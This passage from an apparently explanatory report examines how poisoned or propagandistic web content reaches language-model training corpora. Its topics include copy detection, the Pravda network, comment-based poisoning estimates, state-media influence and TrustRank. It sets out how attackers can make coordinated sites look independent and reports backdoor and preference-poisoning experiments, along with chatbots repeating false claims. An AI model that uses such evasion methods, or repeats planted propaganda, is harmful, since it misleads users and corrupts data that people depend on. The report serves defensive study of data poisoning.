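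Similar searches for a great white shark produced patterns that worked only 45% and 13% of the time, which supports the idea that the cake is special. The comparison is not quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random noise. The public model was also trained on Conceptual 12M, not CC3M, so the explanation holds only if that dataset also contains similar cakes.

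Nobody seems to have planted the cake images, and a consensus rule might well accept them. Their captions are identical and their pictures are similar, so with a loose enough image match they could all count as agreeing. Huang and colleagues do not report how many domains the 798 copies came from. If they all sat on one stock-photo site, they would count as one vote. If many sites had licensed them from the same library, they could pass a high threshold despite their common origin.

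## Deciding whether agreeing websites are independent

If ten websites copied the same page, the developer should count them as one source. The copies may show that the page was popular, but they aren't evidence that ten people checked it. To count sources properly, the developer has to find out who runs each site and where it got its content, and a web crawl doesn't record this information.

Agreement can mislead in three ways. The sites may have a common owner, as in the pro-Russian Pravda network. One site may have copied from another. Or the sites may all have taken the item from a common source, such as a news agency, a press release or a stock-photo library. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines among the false stories that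 spread across several sources.

### Common owners, copies and shared origins

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used MinHash to compare a random sample of 200,000 English articles from CC-News, Common Crawl's news collection, and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many articles' near-copies were missing from it.

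The researchers labelled 150 of the matching pairs and found that 123 were real cases of dependence. The other 27 were false matches, caused by things like identical login pages. Of the 123, 82 had a shared origin (52 agency stories, 22 pieces of licensed content and 8 press releases), 40 had a common owner, and only one involved an outlet republishing another's article. Direct copying is probably more common on the wider web, where it is easy to set up sites that scrape other people's pages.

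The researchers found it easier to see that two articles were dependent than to say why. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts. They agreed on whether the dependence was real for all 100 pairs, but on the exact label for only 84, often because one company's newspapers had all carried the same agency story. The reason doesn't matter much for the consensus rule, since the pair counts as one source either way.

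The near-copies formed 12,243 groups, 835 of which spanned six or more outlets. A developer who simply counted domains would accept all 835 stories at a threshold of five, even if only one journalist had looked into each.

Websites can share a source without sharing any text. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses medical papers that report the same clinical trial in different words. It cites the Cochrane Handbook's guidance for reviewers of medical evidence, which is to link such papers and count them as one trial. Reviewers can often link them using the trial's registration details, but ordinary web pages rarely have anything similar.

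Two websites that show the same photograph always share an origin, because the photograph came from one camera. A developer who took the definition of independence literally would therefore never find a second source for any image. But people can independently decide what a picture shows. If five site owners each wrote their own caption and all named the same bridge, that is some evidence that it is the right bridge. Five identical captions are weaker evidence, because whoever copied the picture probably copied the caption too. However, the strictest matching rule requires identical captions, and loosening it allows the apple attack.

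### Evidence about who runs a site

The registered domain is the easiest evidence to use, but counting by domain treats unrelated blogs on the same host as one source. The Public Suffix List, which web browsers use, includes many platforms that host separate users' sites. A developer could use it to count each user as a separate source, but accounts on these platforms are often free, so an attacker could create many sources without paying for domains.

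Registration records show when a domain was registered and sometimes who registered it. Since the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, most registrars have hidden the names of private owners, and many owners also use a privacy service. Two sites that list the same privacy service may have nothing else in common. The dates are more useful. If forty sites that agree on an odd claim were all registered in the same week, the same person may well have bought them, though an attacker can avoid this pattern by buying old domains at different times.

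A shared server is weak evidence that two sites have the same owner, because a small site often sits on the same machine as hundreds of unrelated ones. Someone with several sites can also rent space from several companies, so sites on different servers may not be independent.

Shared templates and analytics codes can be better clues. An analytics code identifies a customer of a visitor-counting service, so the same code on two sites usually means that the same person reads the statistics for both. That person may be the owner, or a web designer with many clients. An attacker can leave the code out, or paste an honest site's code into the poisoned pages to make that site look like part of the network. Identical page designs are weaker evidence, since many site owners use the same popular templates.

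Links between sites are also ambiguous evidence of shared ownership. Sites with one owner often link to each other, but so do the sites of sports clubs in the same town, and an owner who wants to hide the connection can leave out the links.

Metales and colleagues suggest using publication times to detect copying, because copies may follow the original within hours. These times are hard to determine from a Common Crawl release. The crawler records when it fetched a page, which may be months after publication, and it may fetch the copy before the original. Publishers can also put any date on a page. Even accurate times that are close together don't prove copying, because independent reporters publish at about the same time when something important happens.

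A match in this evidence can be a good reason to count two sites as one, but the lack of a match shows only that the owners are either unrelated or careful to hide their connection. Many owners have no reason to hide one, so even simple clues can reveal a lot of dependence between sites. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) found eleven stock-price websites with identical layouts, all of which took their data from one company. They also found flight-information sites that displayed a partner's logo or embedded another site's search form.

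### Why shared mistakes point to copying

Researchers who merge conflicting databases look for signs of copying in the content itself. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) defines two sources as dependent if they take some of the same data, directly or indirectly, from a common source. That source can be one of the two, as when one copies the other.

In one example, five websites list the employers of five computer scientists. Site A is right about all of them. Sites D and E copied from site C, with a few slips. For three of the scientists, C, D and E give the same wrong employer and outvote A, so simple voting gets three of the five wrong. A and B also agree on three scientists, but they are right each time. The shared errors are a good reason to suspect C, D and E of copying, but the shared correct answers are not a good reason to suspect A and B. Each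 scientist has one correct employer and many possible incorrect ones, so independent sites are less likely to agree on a wrong answer.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose that each site is right 80% of the time, that every question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. For any one question, the probabilities are:

| What the two sites give | If they are independent | If one copies from the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
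|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | × 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | × 0.2 |

Suppose each site is wrong 20% of the time. Two independent sites are then both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and they give the same wrong answer in a tenth of those cases, or 0.4% of the time. If one site instead copies the other's answer 80% of the time, copying alone makes them share a wrong answer 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8), and there is a small additional chance that they make the same mistake by coincidence.

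By Bayes' rule, the odds of copying after comparing many answers are

odds after = odds before × 1.2^t × 40^f × 0.2^d,

where t is the number of shared correct answers, f the number of shared wrong ones and d the number of disagreements. If the odds start at 1 to 4, five shared correct answers raise the probability of copying from 20% to only 38%. If two of the five shared answers are wrong, the odds become about 700 to 1. One shared mistake counts for as much as twenty shared correct answers.

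A shared mistake is strong evidence that two websites are not independent only if many different mistakes are plausible. If the only likely wrong answer is an outdated one, such as a person's previous employer, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of dependence by about 4 instead of 40. The paper includes extensions that allow for popular mistakes.

The method also requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues get around this by repeating two steps. They estimate which sites copy, take a vote that gives copiers less weight, then use the result to estimate the copying again. In their example, the estimated probability that A and B were dependent fell from 87% to 18% after the first vote, while it stayed at 97% or more for C, D and E. The method then got four of the five employers right, and all five once it also gave more weight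 to accurate sites. The first vote has to account for copying, because otherwise a page with many copies can win it, and its mistakes then look like correct answers.

### What a copy is worth

In the earlier example, three independent sites that each multiplied the odds by 4 raised even odds to 64 to 1. If two of the sites copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1.

Most real cases are less clear, because a developer only suspects copying or because a copier has checked or added something. Dong and colleagues therefore give a suspected copier part of a vote. Suppose each pair among three agreeing sites has a 40% chance of being dependent, and copiers copy 80% of their content. The first site gets a full vote, the second gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third gets 0.68², or 0.46. The total is 2.14 votes, which makes the odds about 19 to 1.

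A newspaper that adds its own interviews to a press release is also worth something between nothing and a full vote. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for this by Clemen and Winkler. If the errors of k sources follow a normal distribution and each pair has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. If a developer required the equivalent of five independent sources, a story with a correlation of 0.2 or more would never pass, however many newspapers printed it. The formula is for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to web pages, but it shows how quickly even moderate dependence uses up the benefit of counting more sites.

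### How voting and copy detection did on real websites

Dong and colleagues tested their method on 877 online bookshops that often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked 100 books against the names on the covers. Simple voting was right for 71% of the books, and voting with copy detection was right for 83%. Accounting for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised this to 89%.

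Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison on data from 2011, with 55 stock-price sites and 38 flight-information sites. These are the shares of correct values for one day in each set:

| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple voting | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Simple voting, after removing known copiers by hand | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Automatic copy detection | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| Copy-aware voting, given the known copiers and each site's accuracy | 95.8% | 96.0% |

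Removing copiers helped much more with flights than with stocks because the flight sites tended to copy from inaccurate sources, while the stock sites mostly copied from an accurate one. The two largest groups of copiers among the flight sites had average accuracies of only 71% and 53%.

Automatic copy detection did slightly worse on stocks than simple voting because it treated prices very close to the correct one as mistakes, which made honest sites that shared those prices look like copiers. Over the whole month, it scored 88.4% on stocks, against 92.2% for voting, and 98.7% on flights, against 88.7% for voting. The flight result is more reliable because Li and colleagues judged flights against the airlines' own websites, while their standard of truth for stocks was itself a vote among five popular financial sites.

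Giving accurate sites more weight without checking for copying can make the results worse. One such method, TruthFinder, got only 79.3% of the flight data right. The sites that copied agreed with one another, so the method rated them as accurate and gave them more weight.

That is a concern for any attempt to score websites by their accuracy, including Google's. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) used software to extract 2.8 billion simple statements, such as one giving a person's nationality, from over two billion pages. They then estimated which statements were true and which sites were accurate, using each estimate to improve the other, and produced scores for 5.6 million websites.

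The accuracy scores were almost uncorrelated with PageRank. The researchers looked at 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 to be trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all of these were in the bottom half by accuracy. A developer who gives well-linked sites more votes may therefore be favoring popular sites rather than accurate ones.

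Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues did not detect copying, and they write that doing so across billions of web sources remained an open problem. Without copy detection, an attacker could copy thousands of correct facts from an encyclopedia, get a high score, and then add poisoned pages. The method also has little evidence for judging most of the web. On more than a billion pages, the software found only one usable statement each. Stock prices, flight times and nationalities are unusually easy to compare because each has a single correct value that many sites report, but much training text contains no such facts.

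### Tests with language models

Nobody appears to have run this kind of copy detection on a full pretraining corpus. Metales and colleagues come closest, with what amounts to a small test of the consensus rule at k = 2. They continually trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a stream of news reports, some of which contained lies. Under one of the rules they tried, the model trained on a claim only after it had appeared in two reports that did not seem to be copies of each other. They first simulated the reports and the copy detectors' errors, then ran the detectors on real articles with the claims inserted.

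| How the attacker spread a lie | Lies accepted, simulation with text comparison only | Lies accepted, real articles with text and name comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One report and ten copies | 57% | 1% |
| One report and ten rewrites | 100% | 10% |
| One report and ten rewrites with invented details | Not reported | 45% |
| Two coordinated reports that did not copy each other | 100% | 99% |

The rule also rejected half of the true claims in both settings, because the researchers had assumed that half of them came from a single source.

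The 57% comes from the text detector's error rate. The detector recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so its chance of missing at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and one missed copy was enough to look like a second source. Raising the threshold helps only until the attacker makes more copies. At k = 5, the attacker needs the detector to miss at least four copies. If misses are independent, that happens less than 1% of the time with ten copies but about 96% of the time with a hundred.

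Text comparison detected none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced, so the researchers added a test that compares the names, dates and figures in articles. An article counts as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new compared with an earlier, similar article. The test caught 91% of one model's plain rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. The 1% in the table is also too favourable, because the text detector itself had selected the groups of copies used in that test.

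Treating too many sites as dependent may be safer than treating too few. In a related simulation, the language model phi4 judged claims after seeing one report from each group of copies. When the rate of wrongly merging independent reports rose from 5% to 30%, phi4 accepted 42% of true claims instead of 49%, and it accepted the same share of copied lies.

A developer could instead ask a language model to weigh the sources, but older and smaller models do it badly. phi4 accepted 21% of lies when given one report and 90% when given three identical reports. Telling it that all three came from the same wire story made no significant difference. Newer models do much better when told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reports from two sources, along with the exact degree of dependence between them. When the errors in reports from one source were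 independent, both models' estimates were almost exactly right. Telling the models to count each source only once made their estimates worse, because they followed the instruction and discarded useful evidence. On the open web, however, nobody can tell the model how the sites are related.

### Coordinated sites that look unrelated

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, argues that no method can in general tell copying from independent confirmation using the content of reports alone. Two people who measured the same thing may write nearly identical reports, and one person can write two that look nothing alike. In an experiment with reports written by a language model, Bara varied how the reports were presented and how many original sources were behind them. Changing the presentation shifted a deduplication program's estimate of the number of separate sources by 1.4 on average. A fourfold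 change in the true number shifted it by only 0.04.

An attacker can exploit this by making the sites differ in everything except the planted item. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated such attacks on 25 websites, only five of which were independent. They added sites that all gave the same false answer to one question. When the added sites copied all their other answers from one added site, even 1,000 of them could not win the vote. When they copied only half of their other answers and chose the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when the site they copied from was right about everything else and they copied 80% of its answers.

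Planting more false answers can expose the sites, because each false answer is another mistake they share. With the four-site method, falsifying five answers took more than 700 sites. But when the sites filled half their pages at random, 100 or fewer were enough to falsify 50 answers.

The method can identify shared mistakes, and so reveal an attacker, only when enough other sites give a different answer. On a subject that hardly any other sites cover, the planted claim wins the vote and the method records it as correct. In the worked example above, the shared claim then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2 instead of 40. If the attacker's sites also have separate registrations, servers and designs, the developer has almost no evidence left to connect them.

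## How one actor can look like many sources

An attacker who wants to get past copy detection has to make the websites look unrelated. Most campaigns researchers have found on the real web don't do this. Their operators run sites that share a name, post in other people's comment sections, or rely on other publishers to repeat their content. A developer who only counts domains could still accept some of that content, for a different reason in each case.

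### One operator with many sites

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin news sites that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed in February 2024 and linked to an IT company in occupied Crimea. According to the latest figures from the Finnish company CheckFirst, the network published 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and October 2026, and it adds about 18,000 more every day (Nelly P., 2026, *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*). It only republishes material from Telegram channels and Russian state media, including the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti.

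Counts of the network's sites vary. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model, cites VIGINUM's figure of over 190. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 domains, according to The Decoder. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) found 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) explains that the operators were then moving everything under one registered domain, news-pravda.com. Counting by subdomain rather than by registered domain would give those sites up to 140 votes for the same story instead of one.

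Counting registered domains therefore deals with much of the network, but not all of it. Daly's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots* mentions around 40 Russian-language sites that each have their own registered domain, such as News-Kiev.ru and Kherson-News.ru. An article published on all 40 would pass any threshold up to 40, because the rule assumes that different domains have different owners. A developer can now solve this with a public list of the network's sites, but anyone who trained on a crawl before February 2024 had no such list.

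Removing the Pravda network's sites leaves its stories in the corpus, because the network copied them from other sites. If TASS and RIA Novosti both carry a statement by the Russian defence ministry, the statement appears to have two independent sources before any Pravda site republishes it.

### What reached Common Crawl, and what a model learned

In November 2024, Common Crawl's entire archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held roughly 40,000, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The site offers crawlers a sitemap, and DFRLab thinks Common Crawl had probably also begun to rate the domain more highly. Links from respected sites may have helped raise that rating, though this is a guess. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia editors and X users citing the network as a source.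 Nelly P. puts the total at more than 1,900 links across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, plus 153 Community Notes, which X users write to correct posts.

A great many honest pages also discuss the war in Ukraine, so it means little that forty thousand is 160 times the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor.

DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had learned from this kind of material. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether the model could continue them. Besides Pravda, it used articles from the Russian state broadcaster RT, a Russian operation's site called Reliable Russian News, and Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media.

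| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article on supposed US-Ukrainian biolabs | At least 17 captures in 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
| Glassbridge's news articles | Pages with no article text | Nothing |
| Press releases on Glassbridge's sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and some firms' phone numbers |
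| The Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | Not testable, because most of them are newer than the model |

The 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News show that a page in Common Crawl may have no visible effect on a model, probably because Meta does its own filtering and deduplication. They are weaker evidence of no effect at all, because a model can pick up a claim from a page without being able to recite the page, and models mostly recite text they have seen many times.

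The RT result also has more than one possible explanation. DFRLab plausibly attributes it to the 17 captures, but other sites probably quoted the article because the falsehood was so popular. The test can't separate the effect of one page captured often from the effect of copies on many sites.

A developer who applies the consensus rule has to count 17 captures of one page as a single source. This can change the count considerably. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a family of training corpora built from Common Crawl. FineWeb's makers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Removing duplicates across the whole corpus would leave 58 million articles, so each article appears about twice on average. Many of the repeats are presumably the same page captured in different months.

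In the poisoning experiments, further training weakened several of the planted behaviours. DFRLab's warning that retraining from scratch is the only fix once harmful content is in a model's weights therefore seems too strong.

### Search results are not training data

Most of the alarm about the Pravda network comes from tests of chatbots that can search the web. A chatbot that finds a Pravda page while answering a question can repeat its claims even if the model never trained on that page. Applying a consensus rule to the training corpus would not change those answers, but the company that runs the chatbot can block the site the same day.

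The best-known test is a NewsGuard audit. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. According to Daly, NewsGuard put 15 false claims to each chatbot in an innocent, a leading and a malicious version, which gave 450 answers. The chatbots debunked the claim in 48% of the answers, and the remaining 18% were inconclusive. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda story that spread a false claim.

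Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network had infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests search results. The news site Meduza covered the audit under the headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but the audit's results don't show that the network flooded training data. The answers with links probably came from searches, and the rest could have come from searches or training.

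Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeated the exercise with four chatbots in April 2025 and got a much lower figure. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim. All 34 were responses to narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts that the researchers had written to match obscure Pravda stories. They conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure questions that would get around safety filters, and for failing to separate claims that chatbots repeated from claims that they flagged as disinformation.

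Those are fair criticisms, but the 5% isn't a solid estimate of the general rate either. The 416 answers came from 13 prompts, each submitted 32 times, so they amount to far fewer than 416 separate tests. Three of the prompts were about claims that major news outlets had already debunked. The two audits' results probably differ largely because they used different questions.

Data voids and manipulation can also occur together. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but argue that Pravda would be more selective if it were doing so, whereas it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a reasonable argument about motive, but a network that republishes everything will fill voids even if it isn't looking for them.

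More recent tests support the idea that the amount of reliable coverage matters a great deal. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. When they repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true 48% of the time and Claude 28%.

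One question GDI asked was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Claude found reports by Sputnik and TASS, identified the Russian defence ministry as the source cited by both, and reported finding no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. A consensus rule with a threshold of two would have accepted the claim, because Sputnik and TASS are different sites. Such a rule assumes that agreeing sites did not get the claim from the same source, which was false here.

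GDI then tried blocking 191 known sites in Claude's searches. Answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13 out of 34, though the sample is too small to show a difference. This was a small test of search results, but removing a list of known sites from a training corpus may also leave their claims in place.

### Comments on honest sites

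Comments on other people's pages get past the rule because it treats everything on a page as the work of the site's owner. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that text posted this way reaches a training corpus by multiplying three measurements:

P = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

How many planted comments reach the training corpus depends on the share of pages that have comments, the share of planted comments that survive text extraction, and the share of the remaining pages that pass the filters. Most planted comments are lost at the filters. Only 28.8% of the pages pass basic rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those pass the language filter, and 47.1% of the pages still left pass the quality filter.

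An attacker who picked pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the corpus (250/0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. But an attacker can see which pages have comments, and skipping the others would reduce the number of attempts to about 6,300.

The estimate assumes that any page with comments will accept a new one from anybody, which is often wrong. In what must be a separate, larger count, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comments, of which only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. Accounting for this lowers the overall chance to about 0.03% and raises the number of random attempts needed to roughly 820,000. An attacker who looked for open forms first would still need only about 6,300 attempts, provided those pages pass the filters as often as others and have no hidden spam protection.

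Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. But 0.13% is the upper limit for comments, since an attacker would have to try to post one on every page in the crawl to reach it.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker could plant text by buying advertising space, but they found no text advertisements in more than a million slots on 330,567 crawled pages. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders that fill only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, which is also why it captured Glassbridge's pages without their articles. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction can't read. The little text it could read came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

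Comments that do get through can shift a model's preferences, as the brand experiments showed, but the effect may not last if the poison looks like a real comment. Most of those experiments used text laid out as a conversation with an assistant. For their largest model, with 0.1% poison, Graf and colleagues also tried two more natural formats:

| Format of the poison | Shift in preference before instruction training | Shift after instruction training |
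|---|---|---|
| Conversation with an assistant | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Labelled question and answer | 19.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Plain text without labels | 18.2 points | −0.3 points |

Plain text is closest to what people normally write under an article, and its effect disappeared. This result comes from one model with 1.3 billion parameters, so comments could still harm larger ones.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65% of the documents, the trigger for a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers in 7%, and strings of random characters in 1%. Rewriting might stop the kind of backdoor that 250 documents can plant, but leave most propaganda in place. It would also make copies harder to match, so a developer should count websites before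 rewriting.

### Separate owners who publish the same text

Chinese party and commercial newspapers print articles scripted by the central government. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long overlaps with 530,694 of these articles and 198,872 from a state-backed study app. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

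Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. A list of official outlets would miss the other 2.7 million or so. The people who run those sites may have no connection with the government or with each other, and many probably copied a news article. Checking who owns the sites would find nothing wrong, because the owners are separate. Comparing the texts would work much better, since the overlaps are long enough that human annotators generally suspected copying or a common source.

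Waight and colleagues also provide better evidence than the chatbot audits that this kind of repetition affects models through training. They trained Llama 2 13B further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, when asked in Chinese about China's government, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted state news or ordinary Chinese web text shifted its answers in the same direction, but less. The original model had seen relatively little Chinese, which may have made it easier to influence.

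Several commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from the state's articles between 3% and almost 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from Chinese web pages. The distinctive phrases were therefore probably in their training data. Waight and colleagues report that, in a blind comparison of commercial models' answers, annotators found the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one 75.3% of the time. This difference between the languages could have other causes, and the researchers accept that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

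A developer who merged every copy into one vote would still have to consider which sites are missing. The consensus rule assumes that publishers who disagree are free to say so and that the crawler can reach them. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, Russian-language pages on some subjects mostly give the state's view because the law suppresses the alternatives. Even if ten such sites had different, honest owners who wrote their own articles, their agreement would be poor evidence. TildeOpen's developers filtered their Russian text by topic for this reason, and as far as they knew, nobody had filtered state propaganda out of a language model's training data before.

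Independent publishers are also withdrawing from the crawl. Li, Haider and colleagues looked at English pages from state and public media, which include both the BBC and RT. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the increase came after mid-2024, when independent outlets began to block crawlers, while the number of pages from controlled outlets changed far less. These percentages are based on the 2025 classification of outlets for every year, but under the 2022 classification the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

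The problem is worse in languages with little web text. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual corpus, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. Lowering the agreement threshold for such languages would let in more honest text but also let a few government outlets confirm one another.

Website owners can also work together to poison training data. In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign by self-described AI industry insiders. The organisers supply poisoned training data, mainly computer code with subtle mistakes, and ask site owners to direct AI crawlers to it. There seems to be no reliable public count of the sites that joined, and no published test of whether any model learned from the material.

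The Poison Fountain campaign breaks the assumption that unrelated owners act independently. Some participants may have old, well-linked sites, which would pass the ownership and age checks that stop newly bought domains. But the agreement rule might still handle the campaign fairly well. If every site serves different faulty code, each piece appears on only one site and fails a threshold of two. If many sites serve the same code, it could pass, but long identical texts are easier for copy detection to find. Pages from tools such as Nepenthes, which appeared in 2025 and traps crawlers in endless generated pages, should be even easier to reject because each site generates its own nonsense.

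### Link farms and TrustRank

Search engines had to deal with false agreement long before AI developers did. Spammers inflated PageRank with link farms, groups of pages that exist only to link to a page they want to promote. Suppose k farm pages all link to a target page, which links back to each of them and to nothing else. On a web of N pages, the target's PageRank is

(1 + ck) / ((1 + c)N),

where c is the share of its score that a page passes on through its links, usually 0.85. An average page has a score of 1/N. A farm of 1,000 pages therefore gives its target about 460 times the average score, and a farm of 10,000 pages gives it about 4,600 times.

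A link farm needs no links from outside, because PageRank gives every page a small starting score and the farm's thousands of pages can all pass theirs to one page. The simple consensus rule has the same weakness, since one actor can register many domains, although domains cost more than extra pages, which are almost free.

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed a remedy called TrustRank in 2004. People choose a small set of reputable sites by hand, and only these seeds receive a starting score. The score spreads along links and shrinks at each step. In the original test, they ranked about 31 million sites using 178 seeds.

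A link farm can't create any trust of its own under this system. If no trusted site links to it, directly or through others, its target scores zero however many pages it has. If links from outside bring the target an amount e, the farm can pass that trust back and forth, and the target ends up with

e / (1 − c²),

which is about 3.6e when c is 0.85. The number of farm pages no longer appears in the formula.

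A developer could use TrustRank to decide which domains get a vote, or how much each vote counts. TrustRank gives its seed sites a special status, so the proof Traupman cites against systems that treat all participants alike does not apply. However, the developer would have to choose the seeds.

Links are also an imperfect sign of trust. If Wikipedia were a seed, links added by its editors would pass some trust to the Pravda network. The amount would probably be small, because each page or site divides its score among all its links. A seed with ten links passes 8.5% of its score through each, and Wikipedia has many millions.

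TrustRank is much less useful when an attacker can place text on an existing site. A comment appears on a page that may have earned its reputation over many years, and a scripted article may appear in a newspaper that thousands of honest sites link to. In both cases, the developer would give extra weight to words that somebody else wrote because of the host's reputation.

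## What the rule discards and how to treat content seen only once

The consensus rule also rejects honest content. If somebody photographs a village fair and posts the picture on only one site, a threshold of two sites excludes it. Most pages in a web crawl have no second site that corroborates them, and discarding them all would remove much of what a model could learn about specialist subjects, small places and languages with few speakers.

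### How much of the web has no second copy

Nobody seems to have counted how many web pages have a copy on an independent site, but one open corpus allows a rough estimate of the minimum share of text the rule would discard. *TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus made by removing near-duplicates across 99 Common Crawl releases and recording how many copies each remaining document had. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a language model trained on this corpus, gives the share of the training text that came from documents with one copy, two to five copies, and so on. The developers gave more weight to documents with more copies, and undoing that weighting suggests that about 70% of the English web text had no near-copy in any release.

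A threshold of two would discard all of that text. It would also discard many documents that have copies, because the copies were often the same page captured in different months. The estimate assumes that the developers applied their weights evenly. It covers only whole documents, so it misses agreement between pages that state the same fact in different words.

By the same calculation, 93% of the research papers in the corpus have no near-copy. Abbas and colleagues found that half of the images in their LAION subset had no near-duplicate even at a fairly loose setting, so a threshold of two would discard at least half of the images.

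Small languages lose the largest share of their content. Suppose that an English news item appears on 8 websites on average and an item in a small language on 0.8, with both counts following a Poisson distribution. Of the items that appear on at least one website, 99% of the English ones would reach a threshold of three websites, compared with 9% of those in the small language. If the crawler captures 30% of the pages, 47% of the English items that appear in the crawl would reach the threshold, compared with 1% of those in the small language.

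*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a corpus that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer, so hardly any document in those 642 could have support from several sites. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that filters applied without careful attention to context are likely to erase the experiences of marginalised people, though they don't connect it to their consensus proposal.

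### New findings, corrections and popular mistakes

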